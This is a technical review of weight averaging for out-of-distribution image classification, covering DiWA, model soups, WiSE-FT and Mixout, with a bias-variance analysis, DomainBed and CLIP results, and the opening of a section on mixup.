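SWA and SWAD average weights from a single training run, so the models being averaged share hyperparameters and most of their training path, and they make many of the same mistakes. If averaging works by reducing variance, as Ramé and colleagues argue, models that differ more should make a better average. Their method, Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), therefore averages the weights of many separate runs.

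### How DiWA works

Every run starts from the same weights: a network pretrained on ImageNet, plus a new final layer, the classifier. Each run then fine-tunes the whole network on the training domains with its own random choice of hyperparameters, batch order and image augmentations. From each run, DiWA keeps the weights with the highest validation accuracy. The uniform version averages all $M$ sets of weights:

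$$\theta_{\mathrm{DiWA}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m.$$

The restricted version ranks the runs by validation accuracy, starts with the best, and adds each later run to the average only if the average's validation accuracy does not fall.

The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. Training takes $M$ runs, but DomainBed's hyperparameter search already trains 20 models for each hidden domain, of which ERM keeps only one.

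Ramé and colleagues tried starting the classifier either from random weights shared by every run or from weights learned by linear probing, which trains only the classifier while the rest of the network stays frozen. When all the runs start from this trained classifier, their weights stay closer together during fine-tuning.

### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging can fail even when two networks compute exactly the same function. Take a tiny network with two hidden units,

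$$f(x)=\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x).$$

The network computes $|x|$ with weights (1, −1) and also with weights (−1, 1), because the second set only swaps the two units. Averaging the two sets gives (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs 0 for every input.

Two networks are *linearly mode connected* if the error stays low all along the straight line between their weights. The test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) is to train two copies of a network with different batch orders and augmentations and then measure the error barrier between them. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of its two ends:

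$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}E\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big).$$

If both networks have 10% error and the network halfway between them has 60%, the barrier is at least 50 percentage points. If the barrier is near zero, the averaged network is about as good as the two networks or better.

Copies that share the early part of their training tend to have no barrier between them. According to *Model Merging* (2026), copies of a standard vision network that split after a certain early point in training end up in the same linearly connected region. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes the other common way to remove the barrier, which is to reorder the hidden units of one network to match those of the other. DiWA needs no reordering because all its runs share their pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports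 the same contrast in language models, where averages of separately pretrained models scored close to chance but averages in continued pretraining did slightly better than ensembles.

In *On Defining Neural Averaging*, Lee and Ngo (2025) describe weight averaging as gradient descent on the squared distance to each model in turn, with a shrinking step size. This makes sense only if all the models lie in the same basin.

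Runs that start from the same pretrained network can still end up in different basins. Ramé and colleagues varied the other conditions on OfficeHome with art as the unseen domain, where ERM reached 62.9%. They compared the weight average of 20 runs with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of all 20 models.

| Classifier start | Hyperparameters | Weight average | Prediction ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
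| Shared | Mild | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different | Mild | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 |

The mild learning rates were 1, 3 and 5 × 10⁻⁵. The extreme ones, from DomainBed's original search range, went up to about 32 × 10⁻⁵, and batch size and weight decay also varied more widely. Many individual models trained with the extreme settings were poor, which lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 1.8 points and the weight average's by 10.7, to below ERM. Starting the runs from different classifier initializations improved the ensemble but made the weight average worse, so an ensemble can benefit from some kinds of diversity that weight averaging can't.

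Averaging models from separate runs does not always help, even when their hyperparameters differ only slightly. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results from averaging fine-tuned models that differed in a single hyperparameter, whereas averaging checkpoints from different epochs of one run generally helped.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, give a theoretical reason to keep training mild. More steps and higher learning rates reduce each model's training error but increase a penalty in the bound on the merged model's error. This penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the learning rate. Their theory covers models trained for different tasks, which conflict more than DiWA's runs do, so it supports the mild ranges only indirectly.

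### Why averaging weights resembles averaging predictions

Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the weights and $\Delta_m=\theta_m-\bar\theta$ the deviation of run $m$ from it. If the deviations are small, the prediction of each model is approximately

$$f(x;\theta_m)\approx f(x;\bar\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\bar\theta)\cdot\Delta_m.$$

The deviations sum to zero, so the gradient terms cancel in the mean of the predictions. This mean therefore equals the averaged network's prediction plus an error on the order of the largest squared deviation.

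For example, suppose a model predicts $ab$ from two weights $a$ and $b$. The models (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) predict 1.21 and 0.81, with a mean of 1.01, while the averaged weights (1, 1) predict 1. If the models are ten times as far from the average, at (2, 2) and (0, 0), the mean prediction is 2, but the averaged weights still predict 1. The difference grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.

Ramé and colleagues compared the two kinds of average on OfficeHome and PACS, with the art domain held out of training. When the runs started from the same weights and used mild hyperparameters, the two had similar accuracy, with weight averaging slightly but consistently better.

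Weight averaging and prediction ensembling differ more when the models are trained jointly for their combined performance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, optimise the collection of models as a probability distribution. With a convex loss, the objective is convex for prediction ensembles, and existing convergence guarantees apply. The objective is not convex in general for averages of low-rank adapters, which are small weight updates for fine-tuning large models, because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights.

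### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

The resemblance to an ensemble lets Ramé and colleagues break down the expected error of the averaged model on an unseen domain. Imagine repeating the whole training procedure many times, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the mean prediction over all these runs. For squared error, the following quantities matter:

- The bias, $y-\bar f(x)$, is the error that remains in the mean prediction.
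- The variance, $\mathrm{var}(x)=\mathbb E[(f(x;\theta)-\bar f(x))^2]$, is how much single runs scatter around that mean.
- The covariance, $\mathrm{cov}(x)=\mathbb E[(f(x;\theta)-\bar f(x))(f(x;\theta')-\bar f(x))]$, is how far two runs deviate in the same direction.

The expected error of a single run is $\mathrm{bias}^2+\mathrm{var}$. Averaging $M$ predictions leaves the expected prediction at $\bar f(x)$, so the bias does not change. The variance of the average contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, all divided by $M^2$:

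$$\frac{1}{M^2}\big[M\,\mathrm{var}+M(M-1)\,\mathrm{cov}\big]=\frac1M\mathrm{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\mathrm{cov}.$$

Replacing the average prediction with the prediction of the averaged weights adds a locality term. The full result for an unseen domain $T$ is

$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal E_T(\bar\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim T}\Big[\mathrm{bias}^2+\frac1M\mathrm{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\mathrm{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2),$$

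where $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance from the average to the run farthest from it.

Suppose the squared bias is 0.05, the variance is 0.10 and the locality term is negligible. A single run has an expected error of 0.15. With 20 runs and a covariance of 0.08, the error is 0.05 + 0.005 + 0.076 = 0.131. If the runs are more diverse and the covariance is only 0.04, the error is 0.05 + 0.005 + 0.038 = 0.093. The bias contributes 0.05 in every case. Going from 20 to 60 runs at the lower covariance reduces the error only to 0.091. After the first 20 runs, the diversity of the runs therefore matters much more than their number.

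Diversity trades off against locality. Runs that differ more have a lower covariance, but their weights may be too far apart to average, as with the extreme hyperparameters on OfficeHome.

The covariance can't exceed the variance, so ignoring the locality term, the average is expected to do at least as well as a typical run. It may still do worse than the best run, and DomainBed's ERM baseline is the run with the best validation accuracy.

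### Why the kind of shift matters

Ramé and colleagues link variance to diversity shift and bias to correlation shift. If that is right, averaging should help when the inputs look different from the training data and fail when the relationship between a feature and the label changes.

The argument for variance treats the network as very wide, so that a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the kernel $K$, describes how it learns. It also assumes that each training example has the same similarity $\lambda$ to itself and almost none to other training examples. The variance at a test input $x$ is then approximately

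$$\mathrm{var}(x)=K(x,x)-\frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)^2.$$

Suppose $K(x,x)$ and $\lambda$ are both 1 and only one training image resembles $x$. If the two images have a similarity of 0.9, the variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the similarity is 0.3, the variance is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The less a test image resembles the training data, the more the runs can disagree about it. Averaged over a test set, the variance grows with a standard measure of distance between the training and test inputs. The labels do not appear in the formula, so a change in how a feature relates to the label does not affect the variance.

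For the bias, Ramé and colleagues assume that the mean prediction is almost exactly right on the training domains. If $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the correct labelling rules in training and at test time, the squared bias is approximately

$$\int_{\text{seen}}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx+\int_{\text{unseen}}(f_T-\bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx.$$

The integral over "seen" measures correlation shift on test inputs that could also have occurred in training. If the correct label for an input differs between training and test, every run predicts the training label, and averaging 20 runs does not correct the error.

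The integral over "unseen" covers inputs that could not have occurred in training, such as sketches when all the training images are photographs. These inputs are a form of diversity shift, but they can also add bias, which averaging does not remove, so the link between the kind of shift and the kind of error is only a tendency. Ramé and colleagues suggest that pretraining can reduce this bias by mapping new images onto familiar features.

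The theory's split into bias, variance and covariance is exact for an ensemble under squared error, but the experiments measure classification accuracy, which doesn't always rise when squared error falls. The locality term is known only up to an unspecified constant, so we can't use it to calculate how far apart the runs may drift. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reuses both the split and the locality term for other models.

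The variance formula is the weakest part of the analysis. It assumes a fixed kernel, but a real ResNet-50 can change its features during fine-tuning. It also treats training images as if they didn't interact, although the network learns something about other dogs from one picture of a dog. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that similar examples form blocks by the end of training, and they sketch an extension without proving it. The formula makes the link to diversity shift plausible, but the main evidence has to come from experiments.

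### Results on DomainBed

The table shows OOD accuracy in percent with a ResNet-50. All the methods except SWAD started from a linear-probed classifier. The SWAD results come from Cha and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues reran the moving average, which is Arpit and colleagues' one-run method. The DiWA results are for the uniform version.

| Dataset | ERM | SWAD | Moving average | Ensemble, 20 runs | DiWA, 20 runs | DiWA, 60 runs |
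|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.9 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| VLCS | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| OfficeHome | 69.4 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 50.4 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| DomainNet | 44.3 | 46.5 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Average | 65.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

DiWA with 60 runs was 1.1 points more accurate than SWAD, but much of that lead comes from starting with a better classifier, which alone raised ERM's accuracy from 64.6% to 65.6%. With a randomly initialized classifier, DiWA's average accuracy was 66.8% with 20 runs and 67.1% with 60, about the same as SWAD's.

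The moving average is a fairer comparison because it started from the same initialization and was also the best of 20 runs. DiWA with 20 runs beat it by 0.5 points with linear probing and by 0.2 with a random classifier. Averaging separate runs therefore helps a little, but averaging along one run already gives most of the gain over ERM.

Bad runs can lower the accuracy of a uniform average. When the classifier was randomly initialized, the uniform average of 20 runs scored 48.9% on TerraIncognita, compared with 50.5% for the restricted version. On DomainNet, the uniform version scored 46.1% and the restricted version scored 46.7%.

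To test whether diversity was responsible for the gain, Ramé and colleagues compared the number of errors two models shared with the number they did not share. Models from different runs shared fewer errors than checkpoints from the same run. The less the errors overlapped, the more the average improved on its members, and this effect was stronger in averages of more models, consistent with the factor $(M-1)/M$. They also compared averages of up to 60 models from separate runs with averages of up to 60 checkpoints from one good run. The two kinds of average were equally accurate at first, but the averages of separate runs gradually did better as more models were added.

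The 60 runs in the table came from three different splits of the data, which made them more diverse. Ramé and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over 20 runs to the larger number of runs, but the decomposition suggests that the different splits may have mattered more.

Averaging runs trained with different methods may add further diversity. On OfficeHome's art domain, averaging the weights of 20 runs gave 67.3% accuracy with ERM, 67.8% with a version of mixup and 67.7% with CORAL. Averaging runs from all three methods gave 68.4%, though a difference this small could be noise.

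A later paper, *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), found that DiWA led ERM by 1.2 points on the same five datasets, instead of 2.0. ERM reached 67.8%, DiWA 69.0% and an ensemble 68.8%, where DiWA and the ensemble each used 18 runs. DiWA had no lead over ERM on DomainNet. With a small vision transformer, its lead was 1.7 points.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tested Mixout, an alternative that needs only one training run. At each step, Mixout resets a random share of the weights, here 80% for the ResNet-50, to their pretrained values and updates the rest. It averaged 69.1% and used about three-quarters of the training compute of one ERM run. Its slight lead over DiWA comes entirely from TerraIncognita, where Mixout scored 58.4% and DiWA 55.7%. DiWA averaged half a point higher on the other four datasets.

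### The failure on Colored MNIST

Diversity shift dominates all five datasets in the table, so Ramé and colleagues tested the prediction about correlation shift on Colored MNIST. In this dataset, the colour matches the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. With two classes, random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Method | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 10% | Average | 10% domain, oracle validation |
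|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 | 51.7 | 21.5 |
| Moving average | 68.9 | 71.8 | 10.0 | 50.3 | 10.2 |
| Ensemble, 20 runs | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 51.3 | 9.9 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 10.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 69.3 | 72.3 | 10.3 | 50.6 | 10.3 |

With training-domain validation, every method scored about 10% in the reversed domain, which is what a model that used only colour would score. None of the weight averages had a higher overall accuracy than ERM.

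Oracle validation raised ERM to 21.5% there by selecting a model that relied somewhat less on colour. The uniform average loses this benefit because it mixes that model with all the others. The restricted version, which can leave runs out, also reached 21.5%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) reached 58.5% in the reversed domain under oracle validation.

The shared reliance on colour explains the failure of weight averaging better than a lack of connectivity between the weights does. The weights may not have been connected, since this experiment used a small convolutional network instead of the pretrained ResNet-50. But the ensemble also failed, and it averages predictions, which doesn't require connectivity.

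### When runs learn different shortcuts

Later work shows that averaging can help with spurious correlations if the models rely on different ones. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training images, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

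Given an image of a dog, one model relies on shape and background and scores dog 0.4, cow 0.6 and camel 0, so it predicts "cow". Another relies on shape and fur, scores the same classes 0.4, 0 and 0.6, and predicts "camel". Their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives the correct prediction, "dog". Averaging works here because both models use shape, which supports "dog", while their errors favor different classes.

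Lin and colleagues tested the idea on MultiColorMNIST, a ten-class digit dataset with 32 colour patches in each image. Every patch predicts the label perfectly in training but much less reliably at test time. They trained two networks from different starting weights and averaged their predictions. When each patch's correlation with the label fell to 0.3, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and the ensemble scored 78.6%. At 0.1, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%. With only one spurious feature, the ensemble gained little because both networks had learned the same feature.

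These results fit the decomposition but revise its link to correlation shift. Averaging does not reduce the error when every run learns the same shortcut, because that error is bias. When runs learn different shortcuts, their predictions vary, so part of the error is variance, which averaging reduces.

The same theory offers a reason why weight averaging can beat an ensemble. In a simple model with a feature selector and a classifier, averaging the weights instead of the predictions doubles the relative influence of features that both networks use. This helps if the networks share mostly reliable features, but hurts if they share a shortcut.

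How much averaging helps against spurious correlations therefore depends on how many shortcuts the data contain. MultiColorMNIST has 32 that fail independently. In a set of chest X-rays where the tube is by far the easiest clue, most runs would probably learn to use it, and their average would still rely on it.

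## Averaging fine-tuned and pretrained models: WiSE-FT and model soups

DiWA averages runs that all start from one pretrained network but leaves that network out of the average. Including the pretrained network makes sense when it can already do the task. CLIP, the model pretrained on images and captions, can classify an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and choosing the closest. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its accuracy on ImageNet but often lowers its accuracy on other kinds of images.

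### Why fine-tuning can lower OOD accuracy

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% out-of-distribution, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%.

They explain the loss of accuracy with a linear model that predicts $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ turns the input $x$ into features and $v$ is the classifier. The gradient for $B$ is a combination of the training inputs, so fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that occur in the training data. The classifier adapts to these changed features, but at test time it also has to work with features from other directions, which haven't changed.

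Suppose the pretrained feature is $x_1+x_2$, the correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. Linear probing learns a classifier weight of 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning from a classifier weight of 0, in very small steps, raises both this weight and the feature's weight on $x_1$ until they reach about 1.25 and 1.60, whose product is 2. The feature's weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, so the model predicts $2x_1+1.25x_2$. This fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not 0.

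If fine-tuning starts from the linear-probed classifier instead, nothing in this example needs to change. In the experiments, this two-step method raised OOD accuracy by ten points and ID accuracy by one point over ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit varies widely between settings. On OfficeHome, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that the method added only 0.2 points to ERM with a ResNet-50 and nothing with a small vision transformer. The theory also assumes good pretrained features and a large shift. On a close re-collection of CIFAR-10, fine-tuning beat linear probing both ID and OOD.

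### WiSE-FT

WiSE-FT, short for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning", undoes part of the change after training. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, take the zero-shot weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and use

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the zero-shot model and $\alpha=1$ the fine-tuned one. Trying another value requires no further training.

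The main experiment fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five related datasets: ImageNetV2 (a re-collection of the test set), ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified). The OOD column is the mean accuracy over these five.

| $\alpha$ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
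| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.4 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.6 | 87.1 | 76.0 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

The models at $\alpha=0.4$ and $\alpha=1$ have the same ID accuracy, so ID accuracy cannot explain the 8.7-point difference in their OOD accuracies. This comparison doesn't require a fitted baseline curve. At $\alpha=0.5$, WiSE-FT beat the fine-tuned model by 8.3 points OOD and 0.6 points ID. Of the OOD gain, 4.8 points only recover what fine-tuning had lost, and the other 3.5 points are an improvement on the zero-shot model.

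The effect of fine-tuning on accuracy depended on the test set. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.8% on ImageNetV2, the test set closest to ImageNet, but fell from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A. The weight-averaged model at $\alpha=0.5$ was more accurate than both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on all five test sets.

Choosing $\alpha$ by ID accuracy would not give the best OOD accuracy, because ID accuracy peaks for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.7 and OOD accuracy peaks at 0.35. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the test domain, which here gives a result half a point below the best. The problem is worse in ordinary fine-tuning. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates that differed by 0.3 points in ID accuracy differed by as much as 8 points in OOD accuracy.

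WiSE-FT also helped on data where CLIP was a poor zero-shot classifier. On FMoW and iWildCam, the zero-shot model had under 30% accuracy, but averaging its weights equally with the fine-tuned model's improved OOD performance over fine-tuning alone by 3.5 and 6.2 points, respectively. ID performance fell by at most 0.3 points.

### Model soups

A model soup is an average of several fine-tuned models from a hyperparameter search. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, introduced both the uniform average and the greedy rule that DiWA's restricted version also follows. The greedy rule adds the next-best model $\theta_i$ to the current set $S$ if

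$$\mathrm{ValAcc}\big(\mathrm{avg}(S\cup\{\theta_i\})\big)\ge\mathrm{ValAcc}\big(\mathrm{avg}(S)\big).$$

If the best model has 80.0% validation accuracy and averaging it with the second gives 80.4%, the second stays in the soup. If adding the third then lowers accuracy to 79.9%, the third is left out and the fourth is tried next. The soup's validation accuracy can't be lower than the best single model's, but its accuracy on other data can be.

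The search produced 72 versions of a small CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the greedy soup kept five of them. The OOD test sets were the same as for WiSE-FT.

| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

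The uniform soup was slightly less accurate than the best single model in-distribution (ID) but 3.6 points more accurate out-of-distribution (OOD), so this gain also exceeds what ID accuracy predicts. The two best single models differed by half a point ID and four points OOD. Averaging makes the result depend less on which of them happens to score higher on the validation set.

The two greedy rows show that ensembling predictions helped more in-distribution, and averaging weights helped more on the shifted data. For two models, Wortsman and colleagues approximate the difference in loss between the two methods as

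$$L_{\mathrm{soup}}-L_{\mathrm{ens}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\Big(-\frac{d^2L_{\mathrm{soup}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_Y[\Delta f_Y(x)]\Big).$$

Here $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' outputs for class $Y$, the variance is over classes drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities, and $\beta$ rescales the outputs to give the soup realistic confidence. A loss that curves upwards between the models favours the soup. The variance term always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the models agree or the soup puts nearly all its probability on one class. The approximation matched the measured differences well except at the highest learning rate, where the models were too far apart.

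Soups gained less when the single models were already very accurate. For a much larger vision transformer, a greedy soup of 14 models raised ID accuracy from 90.72% to 90.94% and OOD accuracy from 84.38% to 85.02%. The ID gain was also smaller for a model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet than for CLIP. Unlike ensembles, soups did not improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

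### Combining different spurious features

The variance explanation treats the averaged models as repeated draws from one training procedure. That fits DiWA and most soups, but a zero-shot model and a fine-tuned model come from different procedures and data. The example of the brown dog on grass, in which two models make different mistakes but their average is right, applies more directly. Lin and colleagues developed it to explain WiSE-FT.

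Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models produced a model that correctly classified some test images both had gotten wrong. The reverse, in which both original models were right and the averaged model was wrong, happened on about 0.5% of images in every dataset. Corrections of shared errors were much more common, especially on the shifted data. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the number of corrections minus the number of reversals exceeded the averaged model's total gain over the better of the two original models. The idea that the averaged model simply follows whichever original model is right cannot explain these corrections.

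In the theory, each spurious feature adds a vote for some class. Suppose two models each use two reliable features and three spurious ones, and share no features. At test time, each spurious feature has a 30% chance of pointing to a particular wrong class. In a single model, all three spurious features must point to that class to outvote the two reliable ones, and the probability of this is 2.7%. The averaged model has four reliable votes and six spurious ones. Ignoring ties, at least five of the six must point to that class, and the probability falls to about 1.1%. Averaging helps because each spurious feature has a smaller share of the vote, and the spurious features rarely all point to the same wrong class.

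The theory assumes unlimited training data, so it adds to the variance account a case where averaging helps even though none of the error comes from overfitting a particular sample. The corrected errors on ImageNet are weaker evidence for the theory than the experiments with coloured digits. The ImageNet experiments did not control which features the models used, so the corrections could also come from combining models that each recognise part of an object's shape.

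The theory predicts that averaging works less well when one model is much more confident than the other, since the confident model then dominates. Fine-tuned CLIP had this problem, with an average confidence above 70% on ImageNet-A but an accuracy of 37%. Fine-tuning with mixup and label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability to the other classes, reduced the overconfidence. With a medium-sized CLIP, averaging then reached 64.9% OOD accuracy, compared with 63.0% for ordinary WiSE-FT, at about the same ID accuracy. Dividing the ordinary fine-tuned weights by a constant before averaging nearly matched this result, which suggests that the gain came mainly from lower confidence.

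### Mixout

Mixout resets randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values during training, so each step trains a different mixture of pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues view the final network as an approximate average of these mixtures, based on the same cancellation of gradient terms that links DiWA to an ensemble.

Mixout closely matched DiWA on the five DomainBed datasets with a ResNet-50. With a small vision transformer and a 90% reset rate, Mixout averaged 66.3%, below DiWA's 67.1% but above ERM's 65.4%.

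Staying close to the pretrained weights does not seem to be enough to improve accuracy much. On OfficeHome with a ResNet-50, penalizing distance from those weights raised ERM's accuracy only from 70.5% to 70.6%, while Mixout reached 72.1%. A version of Mixout that kept the same weights frozen throughout training reached only 67.3%.

In this experiment, adding a moving average of the weights raised ERM's accuracy by just over one point and Mixout's by half a point. With the vision transformer, it raised ERM's accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered Mixout's by 0.2. Weight averaging and Mixout probably provide some of the same benefit, so combining them improves accuracy by less than the sum of their separate gains.

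### Were the test domains already covered in pretraining?

CLIP was pretrained on web images that include sketches, paintings and product photographs, so a held-out domain in DomainBed may be unseen only during fine-tuning. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) measured how well an open version of CLIP had already learned each test image before fine-tuning. Its alignment score is the cosine similarity between the pretrained model's embeddings of the image and its correct label. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the presence of a similar-looking image in the pretraining data did.

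They removed images with very low scores, many of which were mislabeled, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They split the remaining images at a score of 0.21. The table gives OOD accuracy averaged over the five datasets, except in the last row, where training included the test domain.

| | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
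| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| Moving average | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO + moving average | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training on all domains | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

MIRO keeps the network's features close to CLIP's. CLIPood averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, as WiSE-FT does, and also uses CLIP's text encoder to constrain the outputs.

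The moving average beat ERM by 8.1 points, far more than with a ResNet-50. But ERM was a weak baseline, six points worse than CLIP without fine-tuning (zero-shot CLIP). Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended hyperparameters instead of tuning them again, which may have made ERM look worse. The moving average scored below zero-shot CLIP on four of the five datasets, by margins that ranged from slight to clear. On PACS, for example, it scored 94.3% against 97.0%. Its higher mean accuracy across the five datasets comes entirely from the wildlife images of TerraIncognita, where zero-shot CLIP scored 33.2%, ERM 39.0% and the moving average 50.7%.

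Averaging also raised accuracy on poorly aligned images by 6.0 points over ERM, so it does more than preserve what CLIP learned in pretraining. These images are partly just harder, often because the object is small, and even a model trained on all domains reached only 75.8% on them. But the moving average trailed that upper bound by 23 points on poorly aligned images and by 11 on well-aligned ones, and difficulty alone would not obviously explain why the gap is about twice as large.

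Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make the test domains less familiar to CLIP by training it to forget the styles in DomainNet. Its zero-shot accuracy on sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and existing robust fine-tuning methods then did significantly worse on other datasets. ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so some of the damage extended beyond the DomainNet styles.

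Pretraining data does not always need to cover the test domain. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), models pretrained on diverse domains did well on unseen ones. They often slightly outperformed models that had seen some of the test domain's classes, when both were tested on its other classes.

### Current scores and the remaining gain

Much of the difference between published scores now comes from the pretrained model. On OfficeHome, DiWA reached 72.8% with a ResNet-50 in 2022. *SHED* (2026), which adapts CLIP to new image styles, reports 87.7%, but zero-shot CLIP already scores 82.4% in the same comparison. CLIPood scores 87.0%, so the best methods there are less than a percentage point apart. Zero-shot CLIP still does poorly on TerraIncognita, where it scores 33.4%.

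Progress is less clear on PACS. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM at 83.8% and GMoE, an earlier network with several specialised parts, at 87.3%. DiWA's reported accuracy four years earlier was 89.0%. Such comparisons are unreliable because the networks and training settings differ. A method's lead over a baseline from the same experiment is more informative.

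Researchers have also applied averaging to CLIP. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) fine-tunes a separate model on each training domain, merges them and tests the merged model on the held-out domain.

The moving average added 2.7 points to MIRO and beat ERM by 8.1 points. For a strong pretrained model, the smaller gain is probably a better guide to the value of averaging, because MIRO already prevents much of the damage from fine-tuning. With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, DiWA beat ERM by 1.2 to 2.4 points, depending on the experiment.

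## Mixup of inputs and of hidden features on unseen domains

Unlike weight averaging, mixup changes the training data, so that the model trains on blends of two examples. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *mixup* to improve ID accuracy, and it usually does. On unseen domains, it helps on some datasets and hurts on others, and the gains and losses nearly cancel over the seven DomainBed datasets.

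### How mixup works

Mixup pairs each example $(x_i,y_i)$ in a batch with a random other example $(x_j,y_j)$ and trains on

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The labels are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The mixing ratio $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and is symmetric around 1/2. With $\alpha=1$, every ratio is equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more ratios near 0 or 1, so most blends are close to one of the two original examples. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the method becomes ERM.

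Suppose a cat has the label (1, 0), a dog has the label (0, 1), and the ratio is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the label becomes (0.7, 0.3). The usual cross-entropy loss is then

$$-0.7\ln p_{\text{cat}}-0.3\ln p_{\text{dog}}.$$

For a mixup label of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model predicts exactly those probabilities. Predicting 90% cat raises the loss to 0.76. With an ordinary label, more confidence in the correct class always lowers the loss.

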